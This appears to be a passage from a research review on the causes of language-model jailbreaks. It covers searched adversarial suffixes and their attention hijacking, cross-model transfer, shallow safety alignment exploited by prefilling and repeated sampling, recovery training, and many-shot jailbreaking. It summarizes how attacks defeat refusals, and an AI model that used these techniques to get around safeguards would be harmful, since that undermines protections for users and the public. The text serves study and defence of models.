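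Pfau counts both searched suffixes and encoded requests as cognition attacks. Wei and colleagues attributed encoded-request attacks to mismatched generalization, and Peláez-González and colleagues classified ciphers the same way. The classification matters because Pfau expects different repairs to work for each type. More training data should steadily reduce generalization attacks, but its effect on cognition attacks is less clear. Rewording or filtering the input should stop many cognition attacks but do little against generalization attacks.

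Adversarial suffixes fit the prediction about rewording. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested three kinds of random change to suffixes. For two of them, altering 10% of a suffix's characters cut its success rate to below 1%. A false story about a threat to the user's life would still work with that many typing errors.

Encoded requests fit this cause less well than suffixes do. Random changes can ruin them too, but only by garbling the message. Encoded requests also work only on models that can read the encoding, whereas a suffix doesn't seem to require the model to decode anything. *From Stories to Features* gives some support for grouping the two attacks together, because one of the three largest shifts that suffixes caused in Qwen3-8B was towards "ciphered-request fulfillment". But this could also mean that the model treats a suffix as a kind of cipher that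 its safety training missed, which would favour mismatched generalization as the cause of both attacks.

### How a suffix displaces the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) investigated what happens inside a model when a suffix works. They studied GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a widely used method that searches for a string that makes a compliant opening more likely. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, using a single harmful request for each. They combined these suffixes with 741 requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

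They focus on a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. Chat software adds these template tokens to mark where one speaker stops and the next begins. When the model reaches the last one, it has processed the request and the suffix but has not written anything. Attention is the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and researchers can block one route and leave the others open.

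Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the last template tokens. This defeated nearly all of them. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text, such as the opening of the answer, defeated them only occasionally.

For 300 requests, they also tried to restore the effect by copying the attention output at the template tokens from a prompt that had succeeded into one that had failed. In most cases the failed prompt then worked. A suffix therefore seems to have most of its effect before the answer begins.

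The next step was to measure how much each part of the prompt influences the last template token. At each layer, attention produces a vector that is the sum of contributions from all the earlier tokens. If Y is the whole sum and Y_T is the contribution from one part of the prompt, that part's dominance is

(Y_T · Y) / (Y · Y).

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to one. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request contributes (1, 0), so the sum is (4, 3). The suffix's dominance is then (3 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 25 = 0.84, and the request's is 0.16.

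The researchers compared suffixes found by search with five other kinds of added text, including random strings, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and hand-written jailbreaks. Averaged over 30 harmful requests and the upper half of the network's layers, the searched suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the others. In successful attacks, the contribution of the request fell sharply.

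More dominant suffixes also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. The relationship held even among prompts that the model refused, so high dominance isn't simply a by-product of a successful attack.

Finally, Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the effect to test whether the attacks depended on it. They took the 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens with the highest attention scores and reduced them to a tenth of their size. On sets of attacks that had succeeded about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

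The narrow version of competing objectives does not easily explain these results. Searched suffixes usually contain no readable instruction, and nobody has identified an objective that they strengthen. The damping experiment suggests that they work largely by crowding out the request, which leaves the model with less information about what it should refuse. The hand-written jailbreaks also had fairly high dominance, so some attacks that Wei and colleagues attributed to competing objectives may work partly the same way.

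The attention an adversarial string receives may also depend on where the attacker puts it. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) examined successful attacks on a Llama model in which the string found by search came before the request. These strings received less attention than suffixes in the later layers and more in the earlier layers. Some of a suffix's dominance in the later layers may therefore come from its position next to the template tokens.

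### How the type of safety training affects transfer

If suffixes exploit patterns in the training text, they should often transfer between models that learned from similar text. Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG in 2023, reported that suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial ones. Later studies found that transfer is much less reliable.

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested 13 open models with suffixes generated on the groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had found most effective. The suffixes barely raised the success rate on the six models trained with preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced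 the earlier results on the models Zou and colleagues had used, so they attribute the difference to their wider choice of models.

Models that learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues trained one such model on answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. It refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as the preference-optimized models, but a search soon found suffixes that made it comply. After the same amount of searching, the attack success rate on the original Llama 2 model had not risen at all. A model can therefore learn to refuse plain harmful requests without becoming robust to suffixes found by search, as one would expect if robustness were a separate problem.

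Whether preference optimization makes the difference is less clear. In one comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset with each method, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They suggest that the preference-optimized version may have been too small or had too little data. Several of the more resistant models had also been tested extensively by people trying to break them.

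In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why some suffixes transfer better than others. For each of four open models, they generated 100 suffixes per request for 100 harmful requests, then tested every suffix on the other 99. Semantic similarity between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred between them.

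How far the suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction predicted success much better. With the other measured factors at their average values, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 for Llama 3.2 and about 37 for Llama 2. Suffixes also transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, which Ball and colleagues consider less aligned, than from Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2.

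This suggests that very different suffixes have a common effect. It doesn't establish the cause, because competing instructions or an unfamiliar encoding could also weaken the signal to refuse.

### Shared text, different networks

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that transfer depends on whether an attack changes the input or the model's internal representation. They imagine two networks that give the same output for every input but represent inputs differently. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x. The second rotates the representation and adjusts w to compensate.

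A change to the input has the same effect on both networks, but a change to the first network's internal representation generally has a different effect when applied to the second. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect of the best such attack on the first network averages zero on the second, and its typical size is about 1/√H of the original. With 4,096 dimensions, that is less than 2%.

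Their experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Attacks made of learned internal vectors rarely transferred between independently developed language models, but they transferred among 13 closely related versions of one Llama model, whose representations were still very similar. Text suffixes found by search sometimes worked on every request when Gupta and colleagues tried them on new models that handle both text and images, but they failed completely on other models.

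The same distinction may explain a negative result about image jailbreaks. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) studied more than 40 vision-language models and found it very difficult to make image jailbreaks that transferred broadly between them. Gupta and colleagues propose that each model converts images into its own internal representation before the language model uses them, so altering an image is more like changing the representation than changing the input.

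Their argument also clarifies the results of Meade and colleagues. Two models that computed the same function would be vulnerable to exactly the same suffixes, even if their internal coordinates differed. So when a text suffix fails to transfer, the models must respond differently to that text.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests, collecting ten answers to each prompt from 20 open models. Two models counted as more similar the more often they placed the same harmless prompts close together in their activations. Jailbreaks that worked well on one model were more likely to work on another if the two were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

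Angell and colleagues then made the models in some pairs more similar by training one on the other's answers to harmless questions. They included some of the trained model's own refusals so that it would not forget how to refuse. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks from the trained model transferred better to the model it had imitated. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that the failure of safety training to generalize cannot be the whole explanation.

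The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Two models with similar representations may also have similar gaps in their safety training, so mismatched generalization could predict the same result. Many of the 33 strategies were not suffixes found by search. If all 33 exploit one flaw in the representations, that flaw may underlie several causes rather than being a third.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effect of the training data from that of the particular training run. They took one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, which produced 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared the results for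 every pair of models.

Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. Models from different runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779. Even repeating a run with the same initial weights and data order gave an average correlation of 0.844, apparently because graphics processors introduce tiny random differences. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

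These results are hard to explain with either mismatched generalization or the theory of non-robust features. All the models had the same safety data, so its coverage cannot explain why two models pretrained on the same data fail on different prompts. If the weaknesses came mainly from patterns in the pretraining data, changing that data should have had more effect on which prompts worked. The dataset strongly affected how often models failed overall, but which prompts worked depended more on the individual training run. This is closer to what Pfau means by a cognition attack.

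One limitation of the study is that it took its prompts from public collections of jailbreaks and did not include suffixes optimized against the models. Optimized suffixes might depend even more on the individual network, since optimization adapts them to it, but Chang and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether suffixes are only unfamiliar input

A defender of the original two causes can reply that safety data contains few meaningless strings, so a suffix found by search falls outside what the model learned to refuse. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) provide evidence for this in *Talking Nonsense*. They searched for gibberish prompts that would make language models produce particular texts, and found that harmful texts were no harder to obtain than harmless ones. They suggest that safety training has little effect on such unusual inputs. If the models had still been inclined to refuse, harmful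 texts would probably have been harder to obtain.

But unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why one meaningless string works and another fails. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested 128 harmful requests on a small Qwen chat model, first on their own, then with a suffix found by search, and then with random suffixes of the same length. The searched suffix strongly suppressed activity along the refusal direction, so the harmful requests looked much like harmless ones on that measure. The random suffixes did not have this effect, which shows that adding nonsense is not enough, though the test covered only one searched suffix on one model.

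The fragility of suffixes supports the same point. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters at random usually stops it from working, even though the changed suffix is still meaningless and probably just as far from the safety data.

The defender could answer that safety training generalizes to most strings but leaves some gaps, which a search finds. This may well be true, but it relies on the broad reading of mismatched generalization, a reading that would fit any result.

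A better test would compare searched and random suffixes on a request from safety data that the researchers know in full, but no study described here has done this. Chang and colleagues knew the safety data but did not search for suffixes, and Ben-Tov and colleagues searched on models whose full safety data they did not control. Another useful test would check whether adversarial training, which adds searched attacks to the safety data, protects a model against new searches.

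### Whether suffixes only force a compliant opening

Another reply is that a suffix is an indirect way of getting the model to begin its answer by agreeing, after which pretraining favours continuing in the same way, as Wei and colleagues proposed. This is plausible because GCG searches for suffixes that produce this kind of opening. *SoK* (2026), a survey that compares jailbreak methods, also found that the attack with the best average transfer, at about 43%, exploits models' tendency to continue from particular opening words.

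Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by supplying the compliant opening. If suffixes only produced that opening, they should have become useless. But prefilling worked better with searched suffixes than with a string of repeated punctuation marks. When the researchers also blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, for most suffixes more than 60% of the prefilled attacks failed. With some other suffixes, the model began by agreeing and then refused.

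Gupta and colleagues similarly found that some effective suffixes led to harmful answers that did not resemble the compliant openings used in the search. They take this as a sign that the suffixes override the model's instructions in a more general way, but their evidence was the statistical fit between the answers and the target texts, and they did not examine the mechanism.

Part of the effect still seems to come from the compliant opening. Blocking the suffix's influence defeated nearly every attack when the model wrote its own opening, but fewer when the researchers supplied one. If extending safety training further into the answer also makes suffixes less effective, shallow safety training would explain this part of the effect better than a lack of robustness would. The effect that remains when the opening is held fixed is better evidence for a separate cause, but so far that evidence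 comes mainly from one search method and a two-billion-parameter model.

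## Shallow safety training as the third cause

Several of the attacks described so far, including compliant openings, encoded requests and searched suffixes, seem to depend partly on how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest close to what the base model would write. If they are right, a jailbreak only has to get the model past its opening words.

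### One token into the answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the request and the tokens before it. For a harmful request x and a harmful answer h that begins with the token h₁,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which safety training reduces the first factor to 0 but leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so a tester who simply asks for the answer will never see it. But if anything makes the model write h₁, the rest of the answer follows with certainty.

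Less extreme training can have the same weakness. Suppose a base model begins a certain harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has begun, finishes it with probability 0.8, so the whole answer has probability 0.4. If safety training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0008. The model now gives this answer 500 times less often, but an attacker who can supply the opening still gets it 80% of the time.

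### Evidence that training mainly changes the opening

Refusals tend to start in the same few ways. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock phrases. To test whether such a phrase is enough to make a model with no safety training look safe, Qi and colleagues prefilled the answers of the base version with one of five refusal openings. This reduced the share of requests that got harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For a base model from Google's Gemma family, the share fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

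Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text that a writer who begins by refusing rarely goes on to help. Safety training could therefore take a shortcut by making refusal openings likely and leaving the rest of the response to what the model learned in pretraining.

To find out whether real training takes this shortcut, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model at each position k of a harmful answer y:

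D(k) = D[ P_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ].

The dot stands for every possible next token. Both models receive the same request and the same part of the harmful answer, and the formula measures the divergence between their next-token predictions. For Llama and Gemma, this divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

This fits the proposal but isn't conclusive. Qi and colleagues point out that KL divergence measures how much two models differ but doesn't show which is safer. Later tokens in a fluent answer are also easier to predict, so two models may give them similar probabilities for that reason alone.

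Prefilling gives more direct evidence. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued with harmful content for 42.1% of requests. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty. The first five tokens removed most of the protection, as one would expect if it lay mainly in the opening of the answer.

Another attack leaves the prompt unchanged. The attacker draws dozens of answers to the same request, varies how randomly the system picks tokens, and keeps the most harmful result. This worked on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests and 84.3% of those in a second set. Even if only 2% of answers missed the refusal opening and then complied, fifty tries would produce at least one such answer about 64% of the time.

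The narrow versions of the original two causes do not easily explain why repeated sampling works, because the prompt contains no competing instruction and nothing unfamiliar. The statistical argument of Su and colleagues explains why a few answers will not open with a refusal, and shallow training explains why the model then continues instead of correcting itself. Strictly speaking, neither repeated sampling nor prefilling is a jailbreak if the term means a type of input. Repeated sampling changes how the system picks tokens, and prefilling requires control over the answer, which the attackers in Wei and colleagues' study did not have.

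### Training a model to recover

If shallow safety training causes jailbreaks, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues tested this with what they call safety recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They built the examples from 256 requests and randomly varied the length of the harmful part, up to 100 tokens. In half of the examples they left it out, so those were ordinary refusals. They also included harmless instructions with the original model's answers, to change its other behaviour as little as possible.

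The researchers had no access to Llama 2's safety training data or methods, so they applied the new training to the finished chat model. The table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after the new training.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
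| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Repeated sampling, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Searched suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Searched suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Request presented as code | 82.5% | 53.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, so the training reached further into the answer. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, and the model's win rate on a test of general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

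Half of the examples were ordinary refusals, which might have produced the improvement on their own. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Bochen Lyu and colleagues trained the same chat model on Qi and colleagues' requests with ordinary refusals only. The model remained vulnerable once an answer was under way. A 25-token prefill still worked 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% with recovery examples. They counted an attack as successful if no stock refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. This test is cruder than judging the content, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

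### What recovery training leaves

Recovery training cut the success of prefilling attacks by more than 90% at every prefill length in the table. It cut the success of suffix attacks by about half on HEx-PHI and by 71% on AdvBench, the set of requests used in the original work on suffixes. The suffix test was demanding because the researchers searched for new suffixes against the retrained model and reported the three best of ten searches.

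The retrained model resisted suffixes either by refusing at once or by starting to agree and then breaking off. It failed to resist in the remaining 18% to 19% of cases. One possible reason is that a suffix also weakens refusal by some means other than changing the response's opening words, as Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments on attention suggest. A suffix stays in the context while the model writes, so it could interfere with a later refusal as well as an immediate one.

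The training may also have been too narrow. The harmful openings in both the prefilling test and the recovery examples came from a model whose refusals the researchers had removed, so they were probably much alike. A suffix makes the model write its own opening, which may look less like the examples. The success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

Even the size of the remainder is uncertain. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also tested recovery training on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that suffix success fell from 51.0% to 1.6%. The 51.0% figure for the original model had a spread of 42.9 points either way, so the strength of the attack must have varied enormously between runs, and little can be concluded from the difference between 1.6% and 19%.

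Recovery training more clearly fails to stop attacks in readable language. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters against an automated method that rewrites prompts in ordinary language. The method succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 92% on the original model. Requests presented as code still worked more than half the time on the retrained Llama model. Shallow training therefore can't be the main reason these attacks succeed, unless recovery training failed to deepen the safety training in the way that matters.

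Qi and colleagues say that shallow training explains various vulnerabilities, "though not universally for all vulnerabilities", and that they did not design recovery training to stop every jailbreak. O'Regan (2025), in the Princeton news article *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, makes the stronger claim that the problem is a "universal weakness". The article also reports the view of Prateek Mittal, who helped lead the research, that deeper training is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient on its own.

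### Why ordinary training stays shallow

The simplest explanation is that the training data gives the model no reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through a sentence. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this either, because it scores answers that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalize.

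Lyu and colleagues argued in June 2026 that training would tend to stay shallow even at positions the data covers. Their derivation starts from the base model's tendency to continue an answer as it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. Formally, for any small number ε there is a position in the answer after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

A model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all of the probability, changing the scores has little effect. With only two possible tokens, the sensitivity of the probability p to its score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For a full vocabulary, Lyu and colleagues show that the sensitivity is below √(2ε). If a change in the weights can move the scores at a rate of at most C, it can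 move the probabilities at late positions at a rate of at most

C · √(2ε).

Training adjusts the weights according to these rates, so late positions contribute little to each update. Because ε grows only slightly with each update, Lyu and colleagues prove that these positions stay close to the base model throughout training. The theorem covers both training the model to imitate example refusals and preference optimization.

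The assumption of near-certainty does not hold in practice. Lyu and colleagues used two Llama base models to measure the probability of the next token in refusals and harmful answers. This probability rose sharply after the opening, then levelled off around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1, and the bound no longer implies any weakening. They reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do equally well, and they take the measurement to support a softer version of the claim. The theorem also assumes part of its conclusion, because it requires updates small enough to keep the late probabilities within a chosen tolerance. The tendency it describes is plausible, but experiments still need to establish how strong it is in real models.

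The argument also matters more for preference optimization than for training that only imitates refusals. Imitating refusals provides no training on the later tokens of a harmful answer, and this missing data is enough to explain why the safety training is shallow. Preference optimization does include harmful answers, as the worse response in each pair. In that case, weak updates at late positions could explain why the model learns not to start a harmful answer but doesn't learn to stop partway through one.

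Bach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a different explanation, which they call incomplete learning. The network's computation at an early token affects its predictions for every later token, so the weights that shape the start of an answer receive a training signal from the whole answer. A late token contributes only to its own prediction, and its signal passes through a longer chain of dependence. Safety training therefore changes the start of the answer thoroughly but only partly changes the rest.

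To locate the unfinished parts, they counted tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model. They found about 45 at early positions in harmful contexts, compared with 30 in harmless ones. At later positions, the counts were 35 and 25. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The count is a doubtful measure of unfinished training because probabilities must add up to one, so any two models that differ will have some tokens of this kind. The counts were also highest at the start, where safety training had changed the model most.

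Their intervention is more convincing. As a Llama 3.1 chat model generated text, they lowered the scores of these tokens, with larger reductions where the base model's preference was stronger. The success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while results on eight of nine other tests changed by no more than 1.2 points. A version that applied the same idea during training was less consistent. It cut the success rate of prefilling from 96.1% to 16.4% on one Qwen model, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on another.

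### Deeper training without recovery examples

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) deepened safety training without adding recovery examples, which suggests that the lack of such examples is not the whole explanation for shallow training. They started with three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from which others had removed the tendency to refuse. They then taught the models to refuse again by preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe answers.

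Standard training presents the pairs in random order. The new method sorts them by how closely the model's own first answer resembles the safe one, starts with the easiest, and trains in three stages. Each stage penalizes moving away from the model produced by the previous stage.

To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took unsafe answers and calculated how much training had suppressed each token yₜ:

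s(t) = ln P_before(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln P_after(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Unlike KL divergence, suppression shows the direction of the change, and a positive value means that the unsafe token has become less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after staged training. These values are natural logarithms, so a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely after standard training and about 8,000 times less likely after staged training.

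Attacks became less effective too. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Prefilling, standard | Prefilling, staged | Suffix, standard | Suffix, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 29.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 31.6% | 13.4% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 34.2% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the improvement against prefilling to deeper training. But staged training roughly tripled total suppression across the answer and increased suppression between positions 20 and 100 by a factor of 2.7, so the training became stronger everywhere, with no special gain at depth. On two of the three models, suffix success also fell by a larger proportion than prefilling success, the reverse of what Qi and colleagues found with recovery training. This may be partly because Kumar and colleagues searched for the suffixes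 on other versions of the models, which weakens the attack.

The staged method may work partly by loosening the KL penalty. Each stage penalizes distance only from the previous stage's model, so the final model can end up further from where it started. That would connect the result to the trade-off in the training objective that Wei and colleagues described under competing objectives. The looser penalty can't be the only factor, because the easy-to-hard ordering also helped in a version with a fixed reference model.

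### Harmful text later in the answer

The word "shallow" suggests that a model should be safe once its refusal is long enough. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal, sometimes many tokens in, and letting the model continue.

Inserting a passage partway into a refusal worked about as well as prefilling it at the start of the response. On the Llama 2 chat model trained further on ordinary refusals, a 25-token passage succeeded 76.6% of the time when inserted into a refusal and 75.3% of the time when prefilled. With 100 tokens, the figures were 85.8% and 84.3%. If success depended on distance from the start, the two positions should have given different results.

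Recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed helped less against insertions than against prefills. It cut the success rate of 25-token prefills to 3.8%, but that of 25-token insertions only to 18.4%. Lyu and colleagues then trained the model to resume its refusal after harmful passages at many points, choosing for each example the point where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. The success rate of 25-token insertions fell to 2.7%, and the rate for prefills was 6.5%. Two newer models from the Llama and Gemma families showed much the same pattern with insertions.

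Lyu and colleagues argue that a model is vulnerable wherever its answer turns harmful, because it tends to continue the most recent passage. They consider the start only the easiest place for this to happen, and conclude that depth is not the underlying factor. The measure of success, the absence of a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, is crude. A model could meet it without writing anything harmful, particularly if it had already refused earlier in the same answer. This could inflate the figures for insertions, but it is less likely to explain why training on insertions lowered them so much.

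### Recognition of harm as an answer proceeds

Zhang and colleagues found that a model can continue a harmful answer even though its activations still indicate the harm. They collected harmful and harmless conversations, cut off the answers at different lengths, inserted the template tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and examined the activations at those tokens. Immediately after the prompt, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the answers grew longer, the two groups separated, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with more than 99.5% accuracy. Activations at the last ordinary word of the answer separated them much less well.

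Some of this growth is unsurprising, since a page of harmful text is better evidence of harm than a disguised request. A classifier can also pick up information that the model never uses. But when the researchers inserted the template tokens partway through a harmful answer, the models often refused, without any further training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful prefilling. With the template tokens inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens.

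Zhang and colleagues compared inserting template tokens with recovery training on Gemma 2. After 500 tokens of harmful prefilling, the original model refused at most 1.3% of requests in any of four test sets. The recovery-trained version refused 47% to 61%, and the original model with template tokens inserted refused 79% to 94%. So the original model could still refuse deep into a harmful answer, but it rarely did so without the inserted tokens.

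Safety training seems to have tied refusal to the tokens that begin a turn. Inserting those tokens again puts the model back in the situation where it learned to refuse, but with the harmful text now in its context. This supports Qi and colleagues' claim about where safety training acts and, like the insertion experiments, suggests that token count is only a rough guide to where a model is vulnerable.

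### Whether shallowness reduces to competing objectives

Wei and colleagues had already used the pretraining objective to explain compliant openings. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attacks, including Wei and colleagues', exploited forms of shallow training, and present their own idea as a way to unify them.

Some newer evidence strengthens the older explanation. On the narrow reading of competing objectives, weakening the rival objective should make the model answer less often. Bach and colleagues came close to testing this when they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred, and prefilling almost stopped working. The preferences learned in pretraining therefore seem to be part of why the attack works.

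Competing objectives cannot by itself explain why the same model refuses a request at the first token but answers it after five prefilled tokens, since its training objectives are the same in both cases. The explanation also needs the shallowness proposal's claim that safety training is strong at the first position and weak at the sixth. Recovery training using 256 requests changed the outcome with little loss of general ability, so the model presumably kept its tendency to continue ordinary text. A defender of the original explanation could reply, probably correctly, that recovery training merely strengthened the safety objective at later positions, but this reply relies on the newer proposal's idea that position matters.

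### Whether shallowness reduces to mismatched generalization

The case for mismatched generalization is stronger, and Peláez-González and colleagues already classify prefilling under it. A model predicts the next token from an input that includes the unfinished answer, and ordinary safety data contains hardly any harmful answers that switch to a refusal partway through.

Qi and colleagues also varied how much harmful text the recovery examples could contain, and the results seem to reflect a gap in coverage. The table shows how often prefilling succeeded.

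| Longest harmful part in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Protection was strongest within the range of the training examples and weakened beyond it. Training on insertions gave better protection against insertions, apparently for the same reason. Training on the missing kind of input largely stops prefilling attacks, so prefilling meets the main narrow test for mismatched generalization.

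The staged training result is the main one that a gap in coverage does not explain. Kumar and colleagues compared training methods on the same pairs of answers, and suppression deep in the answer differed by a factor of almost three. How strongly training acts on the data must therefore matter, as well as what the data contains. But suppression rose throughout the answer, so their result does not show that depth has a separate cause.

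On balance, shallow safety training looks like a combination of the original two causes. Safety data leaves out unfinished harmful answers, and the pretraining objective determines how the model continues one. But Wei and colleagues defined mismatched generalization in terms of prompts, so a developer who followed their definition would have checked the safety data for missing prompts and overlooked the missing unfinished answers. A prefilling attack can use a request that the model has already learned to refuse.

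The proposal is useful even if shallow safety training is not a separate cause. It predicts where in an answer a model will be weak. Anyone with the weights of both the chat model and its base model can check this prediction at each position without running an attack, whereas the original two causes came with no such measurement.

The shallow-training explanation also led to recovery training, a repair that developers following the advice to cover more kinds of request would probably have missed. It is still unclear how much this repair reduces a model's usefulness. Zhang and colleagues found that it made Llama 2 refuse more harmless requests, but Gemma 2's refusal rate for harmless prompts containing alarming words fell slightly, from 14.0% to 12.8%. Peter Henderson, who led the Princeton research with Mittal, told O'Regan that developers face "a careful balancing act", because constraining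 more of the answer takes away some of the flexibility that makes chatbots useful.

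## Behaviour drift within a context as the third cause

A model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it. The unfinished answer is the last part of the context, which can also include the developer's instructions, earlier messages, and examples or documents from the user. All of this text affects the next token, while the weights stay fixed. If enough of it favours compliance, a model may answer a request that it would refuse in a new conversation.

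In-context drift covers three phenomena. A model can learn a pattern from many examples in the prompt, follow earlier instructions less reliably as a dialogue grows long, or move away from the assistant character its developers trained. Any of these could make a long conversation end in a harmful answer, but the evidence is considerably stronger for some than for others.

### Why examples could erode refusal

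In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English word, a model will usually supply the French, even though the prompt never mentions translation. Pretraining encourages this ability because a text that opens with twenty translated pairs probably continues with another.

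The same ability could work against safety training. If a prompt contains a long dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, the most likely continuation in ordinary text is another such answer. Safety training makes compliance unlikely at first, but each example makes it a little more likely.

If behaviour drift within a context causes jailbreaks, attack success should rise smoothly as examples accumulate in the context, at a rate set by how quickly the model learns from examples of any kind. Neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization implies a particular rate.

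### The power law for many examples

The idea comes mainly from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. The team filled prompts with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant behaved badly, then added a final request. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, adopt the behaviour. The basic attack requires control over the earlier turns of a conversation, which Wei and colleagues had excluded from their study.

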